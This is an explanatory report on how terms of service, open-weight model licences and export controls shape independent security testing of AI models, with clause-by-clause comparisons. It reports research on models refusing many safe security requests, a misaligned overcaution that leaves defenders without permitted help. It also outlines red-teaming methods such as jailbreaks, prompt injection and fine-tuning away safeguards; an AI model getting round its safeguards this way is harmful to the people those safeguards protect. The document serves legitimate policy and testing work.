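# How licences for AI models and data affect access and security testing

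## Two kinds of licence, and what testers need permission to do

An AI licence is permission to use an AI model, or the data behind it, in a way that an owner (such as the company that trained the model) or a state could otherwise prevent. Licences from owners and licences from states both matter for security testing, which tries to find out how people could attack a model, misuse it or make it fail. Good-faith testers do this to report flaws, but to developers much of their work looks like the conduct that licences forbid. Whether a tester may go ahead depends on where the model runs, what the tester does to it, and whose permission each act requires.

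### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes weights as the formula for turning an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Separate software carries out the arithmetic, but a programmer who has the weights can usually rewrite that software easily, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

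A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider. Users reach it over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it requests. They never receive the weights. People can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the range more finely. Its scale begins with models that no outsider can use, followed by models available through apps, APIs, and services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). The most open levels are models with downloadable weights and, finally, releases that also include the training data and code and place no restrictions on use.

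"Open-weight" means only that a model's weights are available. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) states that the label does not imply that the licence, training data or training code meets an open-source standard. Some open-weight models come with long lists of forbidden uses.

The practical difference for a tester is how much control the provider keeps. The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use, fix it for everyone at once and close accounts. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this to copies people have already downloaded, and the safeguards on those copies are easy to remove. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which pruning three percent of a model's weights removed its safety guardrails.

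### Permission from an owner

Contreras (2022), in *The Nature of an Intellectual Property License*, describes the core legal meaning of a licence as permission to do something that the owner would otherwise have a right to stop. An owner with no right to stop a use therefore has nothing to license. This matters for AI because Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights at all.

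A licence is usually granted in a contract, but it is distinct from the contract. Contreras illustrates this with another legal scholar's example of a theatre ticket. The ticket is a contract in which the theatre promises to let the holder in. It also gives the holder permission to be on the premises, which would stand even if a technicality made the contract void. Even then, the holder would not be trespassing until the theatre asked them to leave.

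Terms of service for a hosted model are mostly contract, in which the user makes promises in return for access. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) notes that the supplier can change this fine print unilaterally. A licence for downloadable weights mainly gives permission to copy, run, change and share them, with conditions attached. The distinction affects what an owner can sue for. A legal chapter on Google's open-source site explains that a licensee who breaks a promise faces a claim for breach of contract, while one who acts outside the limits of a copyright licence may face a claim for infringement, which has different remedies.

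Technical access controls are separate from licences. A log-in, a cap on requests or a filter that blocks certain answers works in the same way whatever rights the parties have. Henderson and Lemley found that controls and terms often fail to match. For example, providers' terms forbade using models for professional advice, yet the models answered medical, financial and legal questions. A tester therefore can't tell from an answer or a refusal whether the terms allowed the question.

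A single release can combine all of these. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, released the weights and code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Hugging Face, the hosting site, records users' agreement to an acceptable-use policy before they download the models. Datasets from other owners keep their own licences. The policy can restrict how people use the models, but standard open-source licences may not exclude fields of use, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains. Contract terms bind only the people who accept them, so someone who gets the same weights from a friend has the Apache permission without having agreed to the policy.

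### Permission from a state

A government licence is a state's permission to release a model, export it or give someone access to it. It is separate from the owner's permission. A developer cannot waive an export rule for a tester, and a tester with an export licence still needs the developer's consent.

In the United States the main instrument so far is export control. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company transfers controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the clearest fit for these rules, because the weights are the technology itself. Hosted models are a harder case, because users receive answers but never see the weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as a release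 of technology. The department nevertheless applied the rules to hosted access in June 2026, when it demanded a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models. The company then withdrew both models from all users.

Ten days earlier the president had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine models with advanced cyber capabilities before release, and stated that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licensing requirement. The same government nevertheless imposed licensing under another instrument, so the statement that a model "needs a licence" is unclear unless it specifies who must grant it.

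### What testers do

Much security testing is red teaming, in which a team simulates an adversary's attacks to help the defenders. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that red teaming of AI belongs to the older practice of testing computer networks, where teams work under formal rules of engagement. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own, and testers have developed specific techniques to find them.

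The simplest method is to send adversarial prompts. Some are jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page. An attack may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so testers also automate their queries and send very large numbers of prompts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on request rates can prevent outside testers from getting statistically significant results.

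Testing a model only by prompting it, known as black-box access, misses some of its risks. By fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, a tester learns whether its safeguards survive and can better estimate the most help it could give an attacker. A tester who has the weights can also observe and alter the model's internal activity, which can expose dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviours that no prompt brings out. Charnock and colleagues call this full access white-box, and partial access to the internals grey-box. Training data is also worth examining because it indicates which dangerous subjects a model may have learned, and because it may contain private records or examples that an attacker planted.

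Testers also run models against test systems, such as a deliberately vulnerable server on an isolated network, to see whether the models can break in. Finally, they publish their findings, or at least report them.

The table shows which permissions each act may need. Terms of service apply to hosted models and model licences apply to open-weight ones, so a tester usually deals with one or the other. The government column is marked "Rarely" because government permission can be needed only if a state has already brought the model or its technology under control.

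| Act | Terms of service | Model licence | Data licence | Law | Government licence | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending adversarial prompts | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Usage policies often forbid the outputs that a jailbreak test tries to produce, and a few kinds of output are illegal to possess. |
| Automated querying at scale | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Providers cap request rates and often forbid scraping; a tester's own computer has no such limits. |
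| Fine-tuning to see whether safeguards survive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | The tester changes the owner's model, using examples that may belong to a third party. |
| Inspecting weights | Separate agreement | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only the developer can open unpublished weights, and showing them to a foreign national may count as an export. |
| Examining training data | Sometimes | No | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Datasets have their own owners and may hold personal information. |
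| Running a model against test systems | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | Breaking into a computer requires its owner's authorisation, whichever model does the work. |
| Publishing results | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | A report may reproduce licensed data, altered weights or details that the tester agreed to keep secret. |

The row on test systems covers the most serious legal risk. Executive Order 14409 also directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. A developer's permission does not protect a tester from such prosecution if the server belongs to someone else.

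Publishing test findings is also awkward because flaws in AI systems can be hard to fix. Software companies can often fix a reported bug with a small code change, but many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, and a developer cannot fix weights that people have already downloaded. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest longer delays before disclosure and more coordination among those affected.

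### Why outsiders test, and why developers hold back

Developers test their own models, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that no developer can find every critical flaw in a general-purpose system, particularly once people use it in ways nobody planned for. Outside researchers bring different expertise and methods. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2024, Longpre and another group of colleagues pointed to flaws that independent testers had already exposed, including weaknesses in languages with little training data.

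Outside testers can also publish unfavourable results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators judge methods and results for themselves and report them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. As practical conditions, it adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. Downloaded weights help with repetition because the tester can return to the same model a year later. With a hosted model, the tester depends on the provider to keep the old version running and the account open.

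That dependence is normal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says outside access to the most advanced systems is often limited to black-box use of an API and left to the developer's discretion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure facilities could provide it with limited loss of security, but developers have been slow to build such facilities.

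Some of developers' reasons for caution are commercial. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out its size and architecture, and that testers who serve several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Developers also want to stop rivals from training new models on their outputs. These are ordinary business interests, but rules that protect them can shut out critics as well as competitors. The Knight Institute post says the mere risk of losing an account can deter researchers, so it asks companies for safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith testing.

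The better argument for restriction is that security work is dual-use, meaning the same request can serve defence or attack. A maintainer who wants to confirm a bug asks for a proof of concept, a small input that triggers it, and an attacker may ask for the same thing. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a proof of concept helps an attacker. Three security experts rated proofs of concept on a four-point scale, giving higher ratings to those that left less work to do before an attacker had a usable attack. Two AI models then tried to write working exploits, with and without a proof of concept to start from. On the 27 tasks with the highest rating, one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on 15 without a proof of concept and 26 with one.

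Dangerous requests are hard to identify. Even the experts, working from detailed guidelines, disagreed on whether a request was safe or risky in more than one comparison in six. AI models do worse. Of seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested, five refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) suggests that wording is one cause. In its 2,390 conversations, all from a sanctioned competition in defending computers, models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words like "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of prompts with the same meaning but blander wording. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model refused one request and carried out another for identical actions.

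The three open-weight models in the *CyberDualEval* tests rarely refused anything, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results Saebo and colleagues could check. This weakens the case for restricting a hosted model that is no more capable than the open-weight models available, because an attacker will download one of those instead. It does not weaken the case for restricting hosted models that are much more capable. If the developer of such a model cannot tell from a request whether it is for attack or defence, it has to consider who is asking and on what terms.

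## Terms of service for hosted models

Anyone who opens an account for a hosted model accepts several documents at once. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for individuals and another for businesses and developers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT for individuals, while separate business terms cover its API. Anthropic's equivalents are its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*. Testers who try the same prompt in an app and through an API may therefore be working under two contracts.

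Each company also has a usage policy that lists forbidden uses and applies to both groups. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November. Anthropic applies its policy even to people who use its model, Claude, through a cloud provider or another company's product.

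The table lists the clauses that matter most to testers.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Testing affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Bans "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" | Bans jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization" | Sending adversarial prompts |
| Reverse engineering | Bans attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services | Bans attempts to "reverse engineer or duplicate" its services | Working out a model's design |
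| Automation | Bans automatic extraction of output from ChatGPT | Bans bots and scripts in its apps, but allows them through the API | Querying at scale |
| Competing models | Bans using outputs to help train substitutes for its models | Bans training any AI model on outputs without authorisation | Reusing test results |
| Benchmarks | Allows evaluation and benchmarking | Has no specific ban in its usage policy | Publishing results |
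| Location | Bars embargoed countries and people under trade restrictions | Allows use only in supported regions | Choosing who takes part |
| Ending access | May act on a breach, a legal duty or a risk of harm | May end individuals' access without notice; owes businesses 30 days' notice, but can suspend them at once | Repeating tests over time |

### How the clauses apply to testing

OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing", but the plain meaning is testing that OpenAI did not ask for, which would cover most independent red teaming. Yet the same policy permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", as long as nobody uses the results to train rival models. Measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests fits both descriptions, so a researcher who wants to be certain it is allowed has to ask OpenAI first. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners after considering the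 proposed use and its safeguards. An exception may require written terms and covers only the approved partner and use.

Anthropic's rule is clearer because it lists the techniques it covers and specifies whose permission they require. Its policy lets people use Claude to look for flaws in systems they own, in systems whose owners have agreed, or within a bug bounty programme, in which a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. This exemption applies only to the rules on breaking into computers and networks, so it does not allow anyone to jailbreak Claude itself. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude owns the chatbot, but an attack on the chatbot may also be an attack on Claude's safeguards. Read literally, the policy requires the company to get Anthropic's authorisation before red teaming its own product.

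Testers can break the rules without using a jailbreak. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both forbid whole categories of use, such as fraud, so a tester who asks for a phishing email to see whether the model will write one is already requesting forbidden material. Anthropic states that hitting an automatic block is not in itself a violation. The consequences are heaviest for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI reports apparent cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic reports them to the relevant authorities. Neither policy makes an exception for research involving this material.

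Reverse engineering means studying a product's behaviour or parts to work out how it is built. OpenAI's ban covers its "models, algorithms, or systems", which is broad enough to include estimating a model's size from its outputs. The November policy also bans using reverse engineering, unauthorised access or circumvention to extract "protected reasoning". Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their developers hide some of that work from users. Seeing the hidden work would help a tester understand why a safeguard failed, but it would also help a rival copy the model. Both companies' terms for individuals make an exception where the law forbids restrictions on reverse engineering.

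The rules on automation push testers towards the API for large tests, but testing the API is not quite the same as testing the app. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that when a closed system blocks something, outsiders often can't tell whether the model, a separate filter or the user interface blocked it. A tester who uses the API to get enough data may miss flaws that exist only in the app most people use.

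Testers who use the API still face limits. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI bars business customers from bypassing rate limits or transferring API keys to third parties, so a team of volunteers can't share one key. Anthropic bars people from creating several accounts to avoid detection or bypass its guardrails, so one tester can't spread a large attack across them.

The clauses on competing models can affect security testing because testers often use one model to grade another's answers. OpenAI's November policy allows this for evaluation but not to produce training material for a substitute. The restriction covers scores, labels and rankings, and applies even to people who do not train the substitute themselves. A testing firm that uses an OpenAI model to grade a rival's answers could breach the policy if the rival later trains on the grades. Anthropic's rule applies to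 any AI model, whether or not it competes with Claude. By its wording, a researcher needs permission even to train a small jailbreak detector on Claude's outputs.

Neither usage policy forbids publishing benchmark results. But Anthropic forbids individual users from doing anything that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". The clause covers how people use the service, not what they write afterwards, but the company could try to apply it to a test designed to produce embarrassing answers. Anthropic's business contract has a much shorter list of restrictions and contains no equivalent clause. It also treats inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, so it is the safer basis for a study meant for publication.

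Location affects who can join a test. Anthropic forbids users to give others access in violation of its policy on supported regions, so a tester in a permitted country could break the terms by sharing live access with a colleague elsewhere. OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid users to enter information that needs a government licence for release or export. A tester therefore could not paste in controlled technical data to see whether ChatGPT would help with a weapon.

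All these rules can change during a study. OpenAI has listed 14 revisions to its usage policies since February 2021. It promises individual users at least 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that materially harm them, while other changes apply as soon as it posts them. Anthropic generally gives business customers 30 days' notice, but reserves the right to revise its consumer terms at its discretion.

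### Why developers include these clauses

Anthropic says its usage policy is meant to prevent its products from contributing to real-world harm. That is a good reason to forbid jailbreaks in general, because attackers are hard to tell from researchers, but a weaker reason to forbid testing by people who have identified themselves and explained their work. Anthropic requires prior authorisation, which can accommodate these people if the company answers requests promptly and does not reject requests from its critics, though the policy does not promise either.

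OpenAI gives a safety reason for its rules on training: a model trained on its outputs can gain its models' capabilities without the safeguards that should go with them. The risk is real, but the clause does not match it closely. It covers only models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's own, so it could miss a dangerous model built for another purpose and catch a harmless competitor. The commercial reason, limiting competition, fits the wording better. OpenAI might reply that the models most capable of harm are usually general-purpose ones, which compete with its products.

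Developers also have a practical reason for broad discretion. A provider that notices an attack on its service can't wait for an arbitrator to decide whether the user meant well, which is a reason to let it suspend accounts quickly. But this doesn't justify making a researcher who was suspended by mistake wait a long time for an answer.

### From detection to appeal

OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, as well as filters that can block an answer as the model produces it. Anthropic may also ask business customers to verify their identity and explain how they use the service.

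Individual users can opt out of having Anthropic train models on their conversations, but the opt-out does not cover conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic may use those to improve its detection of harmful content. This is a sensible use of attempted attacks, but it means the company might fix a weakness before the tester has confirmed it or told anyone about it.

If Anthropic suspects a violation of its usage policy, it may warn the user, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close the account. The policy does not require a warning first. If a business customer commits a serious breach of contract, Anthropic must describe the breach and allow 30 days to fix it before ending the contract. But it can suspend access, even in the middle of a tester's experiment, as soon as it reasonably believes that someone is violating the usage policy, and it promises only reasonable efforts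 to give written notice.

Anthropic's policy forbids using a new or existing account to get round a ban, and forbids others from giving a banned person access. A research group that lends its account to a banned colleague therefore risks losing its own access.

OpenAI tells users to appeal through its support team if they think it has made a mistake, and Anthropic's consumer terms direct users to a support page that explains how to appeal. Neither company's terms set a deadline for a response or promise a reviewer from outside the company.

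A user who loses an appeal can usually take the dispute to arbitration, but has little to gain financially. OpenAI caps its liability to individual users at $100 or what they paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses the same formula for individuals but counts only six months of payments. The tester's own risks are less limited. Individuals who use Anthropic's consumer products agree to cover the company's losses from any breach of the terms, including its legal fees. OpenAI asks this only of businesses and organisations. Both companies can also seek a court order to stop misuse.

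### What surveys found in 2024, and what has changed

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared one major AI system from each of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They recorded whether outsiders could use a public API, see more than the final output, join a researcher access programme or earn a bug bounty. They also recorded whether each developer offered a legal safe harbour, disclosed how it enforced its rules, justified its decisions to users and heard appeals.

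No company did all of these things. OpenAI came closest, but did not justify its enforcement decisions to the users affected. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. The existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader safe harbour. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

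Later that year, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six of the same developers, leaving out Meta. The report, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, drew on company documents and interviews with researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers had adequate appeals processes, and that developers controlled the access programmes and could favour research that suited them. Most companies also did not communicate model changes clearly or keep old versions stable, which made studies hard to reproduce. The two surveys agree, but they are not fully independent, because Harrington and Vermeulen chose their companies from those identified by Longpre and colleagues.

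The 2024 survey found no evidence of an appeals process at Anthropic, but the company's consumer terms now refer to one. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) also revised its rules on cybersecurity and on agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), because agents had become much more capable. The company's current policy includes the exemption for authorised security work and lets vetted users apply for looser cyber safeguards.

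OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 survey, but the researchers found the scope ambiguous. Its current ban on "unsolicited safety testing" adds to the ambiguity, because academics often choose what to study without being asked. Neither company's terms offer the fast-track appeals for researchers that Harrington and Vermeulen recommended.

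### Known suspensions and lawsuits

Longpre and colleagues knew that four of the seven companies had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. Longpre and colleagues gave no totals and withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

One case involved Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the survey. Southen helped to show that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce existing works, and the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to open new accounts.

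The researchers described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, even though many of their colleagues were hesitant about testing its models. But their evidence came from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work, so it left out anyone who had been too worried to start or could not get access. It shows that companies have suspended good-faith testers, but not how often they do so or how much research the fear of suspension prevents.

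There is even less evidence of lawsuits, and the documented risk for most testers is losing an account. Longpre and colleagues cited legal threats and suits against researchers who studied social media or conventional computer security. Their closest example from generative AI was the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking. That allegation is a warning to anyone who gathers evidence for a lawsuit, but it is not an example of a developer suing a good-faith tester.

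### Losing access without breaking a rule

Users can also lose access when a contract between other companies ends. Cursor, a popular coding tool, offered its users OpenAI's models under a custom agreement. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX on 28 August 2026 that it would end the agreement, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. It is unclear whether the shutoff went ahead on that date.

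In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner and did not accuse Cursor itself of wrongdoing. OpenAI said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought the platform. It added that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, also now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The agreement with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, but would not supply Cursor with its future models during that period.

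OpenAI's concern about its terms may well be sincere, but xAI is also a competitor, and the statement gives only one side of the dispute. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a security team that relied on its models through Cursor could follow every rule and still have to move its tests elsewhere or abandon them.

A direct account reduces this risk. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that people who connected their own OpenAI key to Cursor could keep using the models there, although several features worked only with access supplied by Cursor. Services that give people direct access to OpenAI's models have needed OpenAI's approval since 20 November. Testers who use one of these services to compare many models should check that it has this approval, because OpenAI could otherwise cut off the service and its users.

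## Licences for models whose weights can be downloaded

A tester who has downloaded a model's weights cannot lose them through a dispute between companies, and most of the developer's remaining control comes from the model licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make their lists of forbidden uses binding by writing them into terms of service or copyright licences. An account ban has little effect on a tester who runs the model on their own machine, but they still need to know what the licence forbids, especially whether it forbids deliberately breaking the model's safeguards.

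### From permissive to research-only

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, change and share a work for any purpose if they pass on the licence text and the required notices. The French company Mistral released its Large 3 model under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has an MIT licence.

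Two prominent releases of 2026 use MIT-style licences with an exception for companies that sell access to models. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, lets people "run, deploy, fine-tune, or otherwise modify" Kimi K3. The exception in its licence covers companies that offer "model as a service", which means giving outsiders meaningful control over a model's inputs, settings or training data. Such a company needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. The licence for Mistral Large 4 has a similar exception with no revenue threshold, according to *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article from KIberblick, a German site about AI.

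Other companies restrict what any user may do with a model. Meta's Llama 4 licence (2025) incorporates an acceptable-use policy, and so does the licence for Ergo, a coding model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026. The October 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License incorporates the company's "Trustworthy AI" terms and also protects the safeguards built into its models.

Responsible-AI licences (RAIL) broadly permit use of a model but forbid listed purposes, and anyone who shares the model must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The versions called OpenRAIL allow commercial use. SIL International, a non-profit that works on minority languages, based its licence for models of Indigenous languages on OpenRAIL. It restricted commercial use, so it dropped "Open" from the licence's name.

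Research-only licences allow the narrowest range of uses. Mistral's *Model weights* page lists Ministral 8B and Pixtral Large among the models under its Research License. Anyone who wants to use such a model for a purpose the licence does not expressly authorise must ask Mistral, which can refuse at its sole discretion.

The table considers one common test under each licence: a tester fine-tunes a private copy to see whether its safeguards survive.

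| Licence | Would the test breach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | No | Both allow changes for any purpose |
| Kimi K3 | No | It expressly allows fine-tuning |
| Mistral Large 4 | No | It allows further training, and internal use is free |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 | No | It has no clause on safeguards |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Probably, if the safeguards weaken | The user's rights end automatically |
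| Amazon Ergo | Probably, if the tester sets out to defeat the safeguards | It bans deliberate circumvention |
| Llama 4 | Probably, if the tester sets out to defeat the safeguards | It bans intentional circumvention or removal |
| OpenRAIL | Usually not | It restricts purposes, not changes to the model |
| Mistral Research License | Not for academic research; probably for paid work | It limits use to research |

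### Clauses that protect safeguards

Ergo's licence bans deliberately circumventing the model's safeguards, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Llama 4's policy similarly bans intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Under both, the tester's intention matters. A bank might fine-tune a model on its customer-service records and then check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. The bank would probably have kept to the licence even if the safeguards turned out to be weaker, because it did not set out to defeat them. A tester who trains the model on harmful examples, to learn how much effort an attacker would need, does set out to defeat the safeguards. The wording does not distinguish between measuring a weakness and exploiting it, though the tester could argue that they are different. Ergo's licence allows research, but KIberblick notes that the acceptable-use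 policy always applies.

Under NVIDIA's October 2025 licence, a user's rights end automatically, whatever their intention, if they bypass, disable or "reduce the efficacy of" a guardrail without "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The bank could therefore lose its rights by accident. It might argue that keeping the altered copy on an isolated machine and filtering the outputs was a suitable guardrail for a test. That argument is reasonable, but the licence does not define "substantially similar".

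Automatic termination is poorly suited to testing because the tester loses permission when an experiment finds a weakness, before they can repeat it, and NVIDIA does not have to tell them that the permission has ended. The clause also ends the user's "rights under this Agreement", which could include the right to run the unaltered model. A company that tests the same model it uses in its products could therefore lose the right to use it in those products.

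NVIDIA's *Open Model Agreement* (2026), released in April, has no guardrail clause. Its permission is irrevocable unless the user sues someone, claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright. The new agreement does not automatically replace the licence on older models, so testers need to check which licence came with their copy. Both versions make the user cover NVIDIA's losses if a third party sues over the user's use or distribution of the model. A tester who publishes a copy with its safeguards removed could therefore face a large bill if someone uses it to cause harm.

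OpenRAIL licences cause fewer problems because most of their restrictions concern what people do with a model. For example, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which made this family of licences well known, forbids generating false information for the purpose of harming others. A tester who asks an altered model for false information and keeps the output in the lab does not have that purpose.

Whether a research-only licence permits security testing depends on who is testing and why. Mistral's Research License is meant to allow work such as a university group's study of how safeguards fail. A security firm doing the same work for a paying client probably needs a commercial licence, and Mistral may have commercial reasons to refuse one to a firm that plans to publish its results.

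None of these clauses physically stops anyone from altering a model. A day after Ergo's release, KIberblick found that versions with the safeguards circumvented were already on Hugging Face, and noted that anyone who uses them breaches the licence. Breaching a licence matters much more to a company with a legal department than to a criminal. A ban on removing safeguards may help a developer get altered copies taken down, but without an exception for good-faith testing, it mostly deters people whose testing would help the developer.

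### Sharing, scale and location

Testers often want to publish an altered model so that others can check their results, but they must then meet licence conditions that did not matter while the copy was private. Permissive licences usually require them only to keep the licence text and notices. Some companies require more. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, requires anyone who shares its models, or products that use them, to display "Built with MiniMax AI". Anyone who uses its materials to create or improve another model, and then releases that model, must give it a name that begins with "MiniMax". A researcher who publishes a deliberately weakened version would therefore have to put MiniMax's name on it, which neither the researcher nor the company is likely to want.

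Thresholds based on users or revenue rarely affect testers directly. Llama 4's licence requires companies to ask Meta for permission if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Kimi K3's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Ergo's threshold is $20 million in revenue over 12 months, the same as in Kimi K3's separate rule for hosting companies. KIberblick explains that Ergo's threshold counts the total revenue of the company and its affiliates, not just what they earn from Ergo.

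One of these rules could affect a tester at a cloud company. Moonshot AI exempts internal use from its thresholds, but defines it as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. A cloud company above the revenue threshold could test Kimi K3 privately without a separate agreement. If it then quoted the model's answers in a public report, the exemption would no longer apply, and the company would have to show that its purpose was not commercial. A university that does not sell access to models does not have this problem.

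The hosting rules matter to other testers because few of them can run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type of chip. Many testers will therefore rent access from a hosting company. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot can thus decide which large platforms offer the model, even though anyone may download it.

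A host may also add its own terms. Databricks, a data and cloud software company, forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their outputs to build or improve anything that competes with those models. The Kimi K3 licence contains no such ban. The terms of a download can also depend on its source. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page places its copy under NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement but also lists the MIT licence. Testers should record where they got a model as well as which model it was.

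Some licences exclude whole regions. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models does not cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Llama 4's policy withholds rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. A tester based in Paris therefore has no permission to use either company's excluded models. Whether they need permission depends partly on whether copyright protects weights, which is unsettled, but a cautious employer would not let them test the models without it.

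Developers can sometimes change the terms on a model that people already have. The October 2025 licence lets NVIDIA update its terms to comply with legal requirements, and users must then accept the new version or stop using the model. Someone partway through a long study might have to accept new restrictions or abandon the work. Apache 2.0 and NVIDIA's 2026 agreement avoid this because the permissions they grant are irrevocable.

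More often, developers change the terms for the next model. According to Willison, Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only a naming requirement for very large products to the MIT text, while K3's licence added the rule for hosting companies. Mistral moved from Apache 2.0 for Large 3 to its own licence for Large 4. NVIDIA instead loosened its terms by dropping its guardrail clause. Testers therefore cannot assume that Kimi K3's licence also covers the newer, stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, and need to read the licence that comes with that model's weights.

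### How restrictions get lost

People often drop a model's licence conditions when they adapt it or build it into an application, although the conditions are supposed to carry over. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and of 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Developers who built models with restrictive clauses into applications dropped those clauses in 35.5% of cases by releasing the applications under permissive terms.

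An application's licence label can mislead a tester acting in good faith. An application labelled "MIT" may contain a model whose original licence bans removing safeguards. The application's developer can't grant permission they never had, so the tester needs to trace the model back to its source before relying on the label.

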